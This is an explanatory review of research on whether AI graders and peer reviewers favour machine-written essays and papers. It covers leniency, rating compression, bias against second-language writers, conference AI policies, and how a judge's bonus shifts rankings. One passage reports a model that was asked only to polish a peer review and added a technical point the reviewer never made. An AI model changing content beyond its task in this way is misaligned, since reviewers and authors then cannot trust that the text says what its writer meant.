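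The researchers warn against treating the result as a contest between students and machines. GPT-4.1 received a version of the rubric rewritten as writing advice and could follow it point by point, while the students worked under time pressure. Some students didn't take the trial exam seriously and handed in only a title or a poem, which lowered their average. The researchers conclude that the rubric rewards qualities a model can reliably produce on request.

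### Are language models generous to everyone?

Studies of student essays don't show a general leniency. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had two models grade essays from American schools, and both were harsher than the human raters. These are average marks from their study and two others:

| Student essays | Scale | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, on computers | 1–6 | 4.27 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5): 1.90 |
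| American, on computers | 1–6 | 4.27 | Llama 2 70B: 3.62 |
| American, on patience | 0–15 | 8.03 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5): 2.07 |
| Swedish master's papers | 1–7 | 4.95 | GPT-4: 5.03 to 5.60, depending on the prompt |
| Estonian, 9th grade | 0–27 | 16.08 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 12.42 |
| Estonian, 12th grade | 0–27 | 13.92 | GPT-4.1: 18.60 |

An automatic grader can be severe towards students and still prefer machine essays, and its severity may even help produce that preference. Kundu and Barbosa found that both models could detect spelling and grammar mistakes and seemed to lower their scores for them, while human raters often overlooked them. The human raters' marks on the computer essays depended more on length, with a correlation of 0.74 against ChatGPT's 0.20. A grader that deducts marks for every slip will take many from 13-year-olds and few from a model that makes almost no mistakes. The difference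 of differences would then favour the machine essays even though the grader was never lenient.

Another common fault is rating compression, which means giving good and bad work nearly the same score. In Lundgren's study of 60 master's papers, the standard deviation was 1.47 for the teachers' grades and 0.45 to 0.81 for GPT-4's. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a Cardiff University study of 50 bioscience essays, in which two versions of ChatGPT tended to mark weak essays higher and strong ones lower than humans did. The University of Cambridge reports on a larger study of 761 psychology essays. The models in that study matched the human degree class only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks 'homogenised' university marking, Cambridge study warns*. *LLMs Do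 Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) also found that models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did.

Compression can distort the difference of differences. Lundgren's figures for his simplest prompt imply that each extra point from the teachers went with only about 0.13 extra points from GPT-4. A paper that the teachers gave 3 would get about 5.35 from GPT-4, which is 2.35 points higher, and a paper they gave 6 would get about 5.73, which is 0.27 points lower. If the teachers' grades averaged 3 for student papers and 6 for machine papers, GPT-4 would appear to underrate machine text by 2.6 points relative to student text, even if it applied the same standard to both. With the averages reversed, it would appear to overrate machine text by the same amount. Noise in the teachers' grades may explain some of this pattern. Researchers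 can largely avoid the problem by comparing student and machine essays that human markers rated similarly.

Leniency also varies between models grading the same work. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with 37 teachers on 20 stories by German pupils. GPT-4, o1 and Mixtral gave higher scores than the teachers, while Llama 3's scores were about as high as theirs. A measurement of one model's leniency therefore can't serve as the baseline for another model.

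### Which studies meet the test?

None of the studies in this table has all four sets of marks:

| Study | People marked student essays | Grader marked student essays | People marked machine essays | Grader marked machine essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, blind | Yes |
| *Machine-Assisted Grading* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but it wrote them |
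| *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* | Yes | No | Yes, partly blind | No |
| Kundu and Barbosa | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lundgren | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seßler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three human readers, all undergraduates in Korean language and literature, scored six student essays and 24 machine essays on a 100-point rubric. The machine essays averaged 71.79 and the student essays 53.44. Spelling conventions and suitable register accounted for 44.7% of that gap, and all three readers gave every machine essay full marks for spelling. The students scored higher on creative content and natural phrasing, though the readers agreed poorly on both. The readers had helped write the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from models, and they guessed each new essay's source while scoring it.

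People can therefore also give machine essays much higher marks when the rubric rewards correctness. An automatic grader that reproduced the 18-point gap would be following the rubric as these readers did, and only a wider gap would suggest that it overrates machine essays. The gap was smaller for older students, at 8.63 points for high-school level compared with 24.75 for elementary level, though there were only two student essays at each level. The students' scores rose with grade level, but the models' scores didn't, even though the models were told to write for each level.

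Inoshita and colleagues assembled 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US electoral college, and the same number by GPT-5-mini on the same topics. GPT-5-mini also revised each student essay in three ways, with requests that ranged from improving it to rewriting it freely. GPT-5 then assessed the structure of all 6,875 essays. Because model graders may favour machine text, the researchers mainly compared how much the essays in each group varied, not their absolute scores. They had no human marks, and GPT-5 belongs to the same model family as GPT-5-mini. The collection would suit a full test of whether graders overrate machine-written essays if blind human markers and a judge from another developer also scored it.

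Seßler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that collected all four sets of ratings. Three teachers and GPT-3 rated 400 short English texts, half written by people and half by GPT-2. The summary reports that the teachers' ratings correlated strongly with GPT-3's only for relevance, but it omits the average ratings needed to compare GPT-3's preference for machine-written text with the teachers'. Even with those averages, the experiment would be weak evidence about modern essays, because the texts were only about 150 words long and GPT-2 wrote far worse than current models.

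### Second-language writers

A grader that rewards polish may penalise people who write in a second language. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two graders on answers with informal or non-native phrasing. The phrasing hardly affected maths scores, because both graders gave most answers nearly full marks. But Qwen 2.5 72B consistently scored essays with either kind of phrasing below the human mark.

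A grader's penalty against second-language students can look like a preference for machine text. Suppose human markers give an average of 4 to three sets of essays, one written by machines, one by native speakers and one by second-language students. The grader also gives the first two sets an average of 4, but gives the third 3.4. Relative to the human marks, the grader seems to favor machine essays by 0.6 points when they are compared with the second-language students' essays, and by zero when they are compared with the native speakers', though it hasn't overrated the machine essays. Studies therefore need to report results for these groups of students separately.

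The direction of the error also depends on the grader. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that e-rater tended to inflate the scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on an English test for non-native speakers. Later research by ETS found that ChatGPT was biased against Asian Americans. The groups differ, since many Asian Americans are native English speakers, but the contrast suggests that a correction designed for one grader could make another less fair.

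Grading with several language models instead of one may not help much. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared the scores that models and people gave to academic English written by second-language graduate students. The models' scores were often within a point of the human ones, but the models agreed with each other far more than with people. On the use of connectors such as "however", the models' scores were consistently more than a point away from the human scores. Averaging the models' scores would not remove that kind of error.

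## Do AI reviewers favour machine-written papers?

Unlike an essay, a research paper reports work that reviewers are supposed to judge separately from the writing. Laurito and colleagues found that AI judges chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than human readers did, but an abstract is only a small part of a paper. Two later studies of whole papers seem to disagree. In a simulated conference, AI reviewers scored machine-written papers above human ones. In reviews from real conferences, an apparent preference for papers written with AI help mostly disappeared when researchers allowed for differences in quality. Both results could be right, because the machine-written papers in the simulation came entirely from models, while the real conference papers only showed signs of AI help.

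### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) started with 100 human-written papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. They gave each paper's keywords to a "research agent", a program that uses language models to do research. The agent searched the literature, ranked possible ideas, planned experiments and wrote a paper in ICLR's format. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text. The agent predicted the experiments' results instead of running them, because real experiments would have taken too long and models often couldn't write the code for them.

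DeepSeek-R1 then played every part in the review. Three reviewers scored the paper from 1 to 10, a simulated author replied, and the reviewers scored it again. An area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, added a seventh score. A paper needed an average of 6 to be accepted. In one example the reviewers gave 6, 4 and 5, then 6, 5 and 5, and the chair gave 5, so the paper was rejected with an average of 5.14.

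As a check, Li and colleagues ran the system on 100 other human papers, half of which ICLR had accepted. It predicted the real decision 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores. It was therefore a moderately good reviewer of human papers. It preferred the machine papers:

| | Human papers | Machine papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
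| Won against the paper with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

The other 8% of comparisons were ties. A difference of 0.28 points raised the acceptance rate by 29 percentage points because many scores were close to 6.

DeepSeek-V3 then revised the rejected papers in response to the AI reviews. The first revision raised the average score of the 22 rejected machine papers from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of the 35 rejected human papers with available source files from 5.66 to 6.02. All the machine papers passed within two revisions, but 5% of the human papers still failed after five.

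Some of these gains came from real improvements. For the machine papers, 117 complaints from the first AI reviews did not reappear in the reviews of the revised versions. Two of the researchers checked these complaints and agreed that revision had improved the paper on 81 of them. But for the human papers, each revision also added machine prose, so the higher scores may partly reflect a preference for it.

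To see whether people shared the AI reviewer's preference, Li and colleagues recruited 13 annotators with graduate-level training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study. The annotators compared 15 pairs of papers without knowing who had written them, and two people read each pair. They chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the machine paper 33.3%, and called the rest ties. In these pairs, the AI reviewer had scored the machine paper higher, by about 0.8 points on average.

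### Style and critical statements

Li and colleagues looked for features that might explain the preference. The machine papers averaged about 4,600 words and the human papers 5,500, so greater length doesn't explain the AI reviewer's preference. The machine papers also had shorter sentences, fewer subordinate clauses and a more varied vocabulary, with different words making up 43% of the text, compared with 26% in the human papers. They scored higher on a readability formula based on sentence length and word length. Since their sentences were shorter, their words must have been longer.

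Several of these features correlated with review scores across all 200 papers. The correlation was 0.28 for varied vocabulary, −0.19 for length and −0.27 for subordinate clauses. These figures are weak evidence that style influenced the scores, because they pool human and machine papers. If the machine papers scored higher for any reason, every feature typical of them would correlate with high scores.

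Rewriting papers is a better test because it changes the wording but not the content. Li and colleagues had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, and this gain of 0.25 is nearly as large as the machine papers' lead. These papers started below the average for all human papers, which was also 5.94, so some scores might have risen on a second review anyway. That can't fully explain the gain, because scores rose with the share of polished text. But nobody asked human readers whether the polished papers were clearer, so the reviewer may have rewarded a real improvement.

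*Style over Substance?* (2026), a newer experiment, suggests that a confident tone affects scores more than fluent English does. It tested rewritten versions of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 both scored the more confident versions significantly higher than the originals. Changing how proficient the English seemed had little effect on scores, but with native-sounding English the AI reviewer criticised presentation 2.4 percentage points less often and praised it 3.0 points more often. The confidence result is consistent with judges penalising hedging in factual answers and job interviews.

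Li and colleagues also report that AI reviewers give lower scores to papers that make critical statements. The lowest-scoring human papers tended to discuss bias, risks, attacks or limitations, and human papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more words from a list of negative keywords. Machine papers scored higher when theirs contained more, and their abstracts stayed positive in tone however many of these words they used. Li and colleagues conclude that reviewers penalise negative treatment of such topics, not the topics themselves.

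The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The list includes "bias" and "threat", but also "gap", "challenging", "sparsity" and "sensitivity", which are ordinary technical terms. Papers about risks may also differ from other papers in method or ambition. In the sample review, which covers a paper on fairness, all three simulated reviewers called the topic important and criticised the paper mainly for limited novelty and shallow analysis.

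The papers that failed after five revisions aren't clear evidence of bias either. Real ICLR reviewers had given them about 5 out of 10, slightly below the standard for acceptance on ICLR's scale at the time, though the conference accepted one of them in 2024. A proper test would present the same finding once as a warning and once as an opportunity, then compare the scores.

### How far to trust the simulation

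The AI reviewer may have favoured the machine-written papers for their tidier, invented results rather than their prose. A model that predicts its own findings can make its method succeed every time, while real experiments often disappoint. But the annotators read the same invented results and didn't favour those papers.

Another concern is that DeepSeek models wrote and reviewed the papers, so the main result could be own-family preference. Li and colleagues addressed this by having other models review the papers on three of the ten topics:

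| AI reviewer | Human papers | Machine papers | Machine lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

GPT-4o and Gemini, which aren't related to DeepSeek, both favoured the machine-written papers, and Gemini did so by a wider margin than DeepSeek. These are the study's most relevant figures on preference for machine text, but they probably cover only about 30 papers of each kind, and Li and colleagues didn't compare them with human verdicts. They also name Qwen3 as a reviewer in this test but leave it out of the table of scores.

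The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. Out of 100 pairs, Li and colleagues chose the 15 with the largest score gaps in favour of the machine paper. If an AI reviewer's scores contain random error, the largest gaps will tend to be those where the error helped the machine paper most. People would then disagree with the reviewer about these pairs even if the reviewer had no general bias. A random sample of pairs would have avoided this problem.

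The sample was also small. Each pair received two verdicts, so the percentages amount to 17 verdicts for the human paper, 10 for the machine paper and three ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Only seven of the 13 annotators had reviewed papers before. However, Li and colleagues had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide their origin, which probably made those papers look worse.

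### Real papers and real reviews

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied more than 125,000 pairs of a real paper and one of its reviews, drawn from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. ICLR is the most useful of the three because it publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

Nobody had recorded which papers and reviews involved AI, so Sharma and colleagues estimated it from word frequencies. Their method treats a text as a mixture

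$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

where $P$ is the distribution of words in human text, $Q$ is the distribution in model text, and $\alpha$ is the share that best fits the text in question. They called a paper or review "LLM-assisted" if $\alpha$ was above 0.15. By this standard, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. The average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
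|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviewers were kinder to every kind of paper, but they were 0.38 points kinder to AI-assisted papers than to human ones. This is a difference of differences. Sharma and colleagues used a regression to estimate it while adjusting for subject area, since some fields may use AI more and also have different scoring habits:

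$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_i + \beta_2 T_{ij} + \beta_3 X_i T_{ij} + \gamma' Z_i + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the rating that review $j$ gives paper $i$. $X_i$ is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 for a human one, $T_{ij}$ is 1 for an AI-assisted review and 0 for a human one, $Z_i$ records the subject area, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Switching from a human review to an AI-assisted one adds $\beta_2$ to the expected rating of a human paper and $\beta_2 + \beta_3$ to that of an AI-assisted paper. The interaction term $\beta_3$ is therefore how much more the switch adds for AI-assisted papers than for human ones. It was +0.376, with a 95% interval from 0.221 to 0.532.

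A positive $\beta_3$ could mean that AI-assisted reviewers favour machine prose, or that human reviewers recognise it and mark it down, as people do when they see a text labelled as AI-written. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures only how the two groups of reviewers differ.

It also compares different papers with one another. To avoid this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average AI-assisted rating. AI-assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher for the 405 AI-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for the rest. The extra advantage for AI-assisted papers was now only 0.096 points, and the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.058 in a one-sided test). The corresponding difference for soundness, scored from 1 to 4, was 0.08 and was statistically significant.

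This comparison controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers choose whether to use AI, and those who do may be more lenient even without it.

When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression on accepted ICLR papers only, the interaction term was +0.134 and not significant (p = 0.30). They treat this as evidence that the favouritism disappears among good papers. But the confidence interval, −0.120 to 0.387, includes the 0.376 found for all papers. Only 164 of the 23,590 pairs combined an AI-assisted paper with an AI-assisted review. Acceptance also depends partly on the ratings, so looking only at accepted papers can hide differences in ratings.

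Results from the other conferences, where about 95% of the papers were accepted ones, are mixed:

| Conference | Rating scale | Interaction term | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 1–10 | +0.281 | 0.190 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1–6 | +0.183 | 0.031 |
| ICML 2025 | 1–5 | +0.085 | 0.386 |

Sharma and colleagues describe all three estimates as null results, although the NeurIPS 2025 estimate is statistically significant. All three are positive, which would be somewhat surprising if the true effect were zero.

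### How leniency can look like favouritism

Sharma and colleagues say the ICLR results could arise because AI-assisted reviews are more lenient toward weak papers, without any preference for machine text. They set aside one human review of each paper as a rough guide to its quality and studied the remaining reviews. When the reserved score was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. The gap nearly disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers were overrepresented among the weak ones, making up 6.2% of papers with a reserved score of 3 or lower and 2.2% of those with 8 or higher.

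These two facts can make reviewers look biased when they aren't. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.45 points to every paper in the lowest group and nothing to the rest. The lowest group contains 52% of the AI-assisted papers in this analysis but only 28% of the human ones. The average bonus is then 0.23 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.12 for human papers. The reviewers appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.11 points, although they treat equally weak papers alike.

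That is close to the within-paper estimate, but less than a third of the regression's 0.376. If there is no favouritism, the rest of the 0.376 must come from other differences between the papers, such as topic or clarity, which the within-paper comparison removes.

Sharma and colleagues then repeated the within-paper comparison for each level of quality:

| Reserved human score | AI-assisted papers | Human papers | Extra kindness to AI-assisted papers | p |
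|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | 2,595 | +0.04 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.08 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.09 | 0.52 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | 1,287 | +0.37 | 0.14 |

None of these differences is significant. Their average, weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers, is about 0.05 points, roughly half the estimate without quality groups. This supports the leniency explanation, but groups of 29 to 173 papers are too small to rule out a modest preference.

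Leniency towards weak papers explains the regressions within quality groups less well. The interaction term was about 0.1 for the weakest papers, 0.5 for those in the middle and 0.2 for the strongest, and it was significant only in the middle group. If leniency explained everything, the term should have been close to zero in every group. A single reviewer's score is a noisy guide to quality, so the AI-assisted papers in the middle group may still have been weaker than the human ones. Even so, leniency of only 0.4 to 0.5 points is unlikely to produce a term of 0.5.

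An AI-assisted review also reflects the person who submitted it, so Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review samples of papers from 2025 on its own. The table shows how much higher GPT-4o's ratings were than the human ratings of the same papers.

| Papers | Excess on AI-assisted papers | Excess on human papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, all | 2.248 | 1.623 | +0.625 |
| ICLR, accepted | 0.674 | 0.712 | −0.038 |
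| NeurIPS | 0.408 | 0.383 | +0.025 |
| ICML | 0.774 | 0.759 | +0.015 |

Rating compression can explain the +0.625 without any favouritism. GPT-4o gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality, while human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15 and human-written papers 5.12. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would have no preference, yet its ratings would exceed the human averages by 2.35 points on AI-assisted papers and 1.38 on human-written ones, a difference of 0.97. GPT-4o's difference was smaller, so it probably rated the AI-assisted papers slightly lower than the human-written ones.

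Compression also makes the result for accepted papers less reassuring. Human reviewers gave accepted papers of both kinds almost the same average, 6.48 and 6.47. The near-zero difference could therefore come from a fair reviewer or from one that can't tell papers apart and gives them all 6.5.

In the simulated conference, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini all gave the machine-written papers higher average scores than the human-written ones. Rating compression can't explain this, because it narrows the gap between two groups of papers but can't put the weaker group ahead. The machine-written papers scored higher either because of their prose or because of something else about them, such as their invented results.

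The two studies are compatible if AI reviewers give machine-written prose a small bonus. A bonus of 0.25 points, as in the polishing experiment, would be hard to see in the real data because human reviewers scored AI-assisted ICLR papers about a point lower than human-written ones, and people could adjust a model's score before submitting it. The 15% threshold may also put many lightly AI-edited papers in the human group, which would make a real preference look smaller. Sharma and colleagues' data are evidence against a large preference for AI-assisted papers, but they don't show how AI reviewers treat papers written entirely by a model.

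### Are newer AI reviewers still lenient?

The leniency explanation works only if AI reviewers are more lenient towards weak papers than strong ones. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), Zhu, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Its scores averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers. On average, its scores were 2.48 points higher than the human scores for ICLR papers that people rated 3.5, and 0.34 points lower for those that people rated 7.5.

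Zhu and colleagues calculated that 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers in their sample would have passed on GPT-5-mini's scores. But they set the pass mark at 5, slightly below the acceptance standard on ICLR's scale. Rejected papers with a human average of 5 or more would also have passed on their human scores, so the figure overstates how far the model departed from human reviewers.

Stricter instructions lowered the scores but didn't make them more informative. When the prompt included a sample paper for each possible score, GPT-5-mini gave half the papers an 8. With instructions to be a tough evaluator, it gave only 7% an 8, and its average fell from about 6.8 to 5.8, close to the human average. But it gave 73% of the papers the same score, a 6.

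*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that AI reviewers gave ICLR papers higher scores than human reviewers did, with less spread. Human scores averaged 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A GPT model averaged 6.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Llama and Qwen both averaged 7.9, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.7 respectively.

The gap between the scores in AI-generated and human reviews is far smaller when people submit the reviews to a conference than in the experiments. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were almost entirely AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in AI-generated reviews and 4.13 in human ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers may ask the model to be critical, lower its score, or use it only to expand their own notes.

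The leading models of early 2026 seem less lenient towards weak papers, with one exception. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, matched by topic and divided equally between rejected papers, papers accepted as posters, and papers from the small group selected for talks. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

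| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings didn't differ significantly from people's for rejected papers or posters, but were lower for papers selected for talks. Gemini rated all three groups higher than people did and gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8. All three models distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but none distinguished posters from talks. They therefore improved on GPT-4o, whose ratings were nearly constant, though their ratings of the best papers were still somewhat compressed.

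They also stressed different weaknesses. The models complained more often about missing comparisons with existing methods, and people complained more often about computing costs.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez didn't record which papers were machine-written, so their study can't show whether these models prefer such papers. It does suggest that the false favouritism Sharma and colleagues describe should be weaker with newer reviewers. GPT-5.4 and Claude weren't noticeably more lenient with weak papers. Gemini was, but it was also more lenient with strong ones, and a bonus given to every paper cancels out when one difference in scores is subtracted from another. The models could give only even scores, so medians may hide smaller differences.

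Models can also be harsher than people when they have a different task. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it for the final decision. It accepted 19.1%, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5%. Yet chairs whose written decisions showed signs of AI help had about 24% higher odds of accepting a paper than other chairs, given the same scores, so they apparently weren't just copying the model's verdict. Perhaps they used AI mainly to write up acceptances, which need less detailed criticism than rejections.

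### What conferences allow

Conferences differ on whether AI may take part in reviewing. Sharma and colleagues describe a pilot run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which authors receive an AI review in addition to the human ones, and area chairs receive AI summaries of the discussion.

ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 set out two options. Policy A bans the use of language models in reviewing, and Policy B permits it within limits. Authors choose whether to require Policy A for their papers or also allow Policy B, reviewers state which policy they want to follow, and the conference matches them. Under both policies, reviewers are responsible for everything in their reviews.

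Sharma and colleagues object that this matching could lead ICML to accept more weak AI-assisted papers, because AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak work. Their objection assumes that authors who use AI are more likely to allow Policy B. That seems plausible, but under the policy authors state only how they want their paper reviewed, not how they wrote it.

According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without considering their merits. It did so to punish several hundred of the papers' authors who also had to serve as reviewers and had used language models in ways they had agreed not to.

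Rules that permit only some uses of LLMs are harder to enforce. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes human-written reviews that a detector labelled as AI-written after a model had only polished them. A conference that relied on the detector would punish people who had obeyed the rules. Polishing can also change the content. In one case, a model that was asked only to polish a review added a technical point the reviewer had never made.

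In November 2025, after complaints about machine-written papers and poor AI reviews, ICLR (2025) restated its policy that authors and reviewers must disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for the output. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which covers the 2027 conference, goes further by requiring authors to describe their use of AI in the submission form and in a compulsory section of the paper.

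Reviewers for ICLR 2027 must first file an unpolished report, which they may not generate with AI. They may then polish the review with a model, but ICLR asks them to share everything they typed into it. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between the first report and the final review as misrepresentation, and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers. Comparing the two texts makes ICLR less dependent on detectors. The comparison would not catch a reviewer who asks a model to assess the paper and then writes the first report by hand, and that review could still reflect the model's leniency or preference for certain prose.

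## How far does the preference distort an evaluation?

A preference for machine text does not affect the result of a contest in which models wrote every entry, if the judge favours them all equally. It can change the result when models compete with people, when the judge favours some models' prose over others', or when scores decide who gets a limited number of places.

### The same bonus for every model

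Suppose a judge gives text $i$ the score

$$S_i = q_i + b\,m_i$$

where $q_i$ is the score blind readers would give, $m_i$ is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text, and $b$ is the bonus. For two models the difference is

$$S_1 - S_2 = (q_1 + b) - (q_2 + b) = q_1 - q_2$$

If a judge adds the same bonus $b$ to every machine-written text, the bonus cancels when two models are compared, so their order and the gap between them don't change. A person's text gets no bonus. If readers would score a model's text $q_1$ and the person's $q_h$, the judge puts the model ahead by $q_1 - q_h + b$, and the person wins only if $q_h$ is more than $b$ above $q_1$. For example, if two models deserve 7.0 and 6.5 and a person deserves 7.2, a bonus of 1 raises the models to 8.0 and 7.5, which keeps them half a point apart but moves the person from first to last. This kind of bias could therefore overturn a claim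 that a model beats doctors or professional writers, but not a claim that one model beats another.

The bonus for machine-written text cancels out in a comparison between models only if it doesn't push their scores to the top of the scale. Tutone and colleagues point out that where the judge of the Reddit stories gave every machine story full marks, its scores couldn't distinguish the five models that had written them.

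### The size of the bonus in log-odds and Elo points

Percentages are a poor unit for measuring the bonus, because a rise from 50% to 60% is a much smaller change than a rise from 89% to 99%. Odds avoid this problem. A text that wins with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is zero at 50% and equally far from zero at 20% and 80%. Elo ratings, which come from chess and which some chatbot leaderboards use, put the same quantity on another scale:

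$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 173.7 \times \text{log-odds}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%.

The table applies this to the rates at which people and judges chose machine text in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues.

| Text | People | Judges | Shift in log-odds | Shift in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 0.82 | 142 |
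| Abstracts, by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 0.45 | 77 |
| Products, by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 2.67 | 463 |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 1.56 | 271 |

If readers liked a human and a machine text equally, a shift of 142 points would lead a judge to choose the machine text 69% of the time, and a shift of 463 points would raise that to 94%. With the smaller shift, readers would have to prefer a person's abstract 69% of the time for the judge to choose it as often as the machine's.

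These figures are rough because the panel of human readers was very small. Replacing one reader could put the shift anywhere from zero to 262 Elo points for GPT-4's abstracts, and from 342 to 615 for its product descriptions. The choice of judge matters about as much. Żatuchin reports rates of 77% to 95% for individual judges on GPT-4's product descriptions, which correspond to shifts of 310 to 611 points. The product bonus is therefore large even at the low end of these ranges, but the abstract bonus may not exist.

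### When the bonus varies

If each model has its own bonus $b_i$, the difference between two models becomes

$$S_1 - S_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

and the weaker model comes out ahead if its extra bonus exceeds its shortfall in quality.

The product experiment suggests that bonuses do vary. Measured against the sellers' descriptions, GPT-4 was 56 Elo points ahead of GPT-3.5 with people and 248 points ahead with judges. The order was the same, but the judges' gap was more than four times as wide. Suppose a third model wrote descriptions that people rated 100 points above GPT-4's, in a style that earned only GPT-3.5's bonus. Judges would place it 92 points below GPT-4. (Neither people nor judges compared the two GPT models directly, so this calculation assumes that Elo differences add up.)

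A leaderboard that contains no human text can still rank models wrongly if its judge favors lists or padding, because some models use more of them than others.

### Losing a place at a cut-off

When a score decides who gets through, how far the preference distorts the result depends on how many applicants score near the cut-off. In this invented example, 200 people apply for 40 places. Half write their own applications and half use a model, and the two groups are equally good. A fair judge gives each application the merit score in the first column. A biased judge adds one point to each machine-written application, and a random draw settles ties.

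| Merit score | Applicants in each group | Places, fair judge (own words / model) | Places, biased judge (own words / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 / 15 | 5 / 15 |
| 7 | 30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| 6 or lower | 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 / 20 | 10 / 30 |

The bonus halves the number of places that go to people who wrote their own applications. The strongest five of them keep their places, and the weakest 80 would have been rejected anyway, so the whole loss falls on those who scored 8. Ten of them lose their places to model users who scored 7.

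If the pass mark were 8 and places were unlimited, the same bonus would not hurt people who wrote their own applications. All 20 of them with an 8 or a 9 would still pass, while the number of model users who pass would rise from 20 to 50. In the simulated conference, the machine papers' small lead also had a larger effect because many papers scored near the pass mark.

### Scores from different judges

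A cut-off also depends on how severe the judge is. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) measured judges' severity using questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five models and local clinicians answered the questions. Six other clinicians and five AI judges rated a sample of 524 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, clarity and potential harm.

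The study reports odds ratios, which compare the odds that a judge gives a higher rating with the odds that clinicians do. A ratio of 1 means the judge and the clinicians are equally severe. The last column illustrates each ratio using an answer that clinicians rate 4 or higher half the time.

| Judge | Odds ratio | How often the judge would give at least a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 25% |
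| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.81 | 85% |

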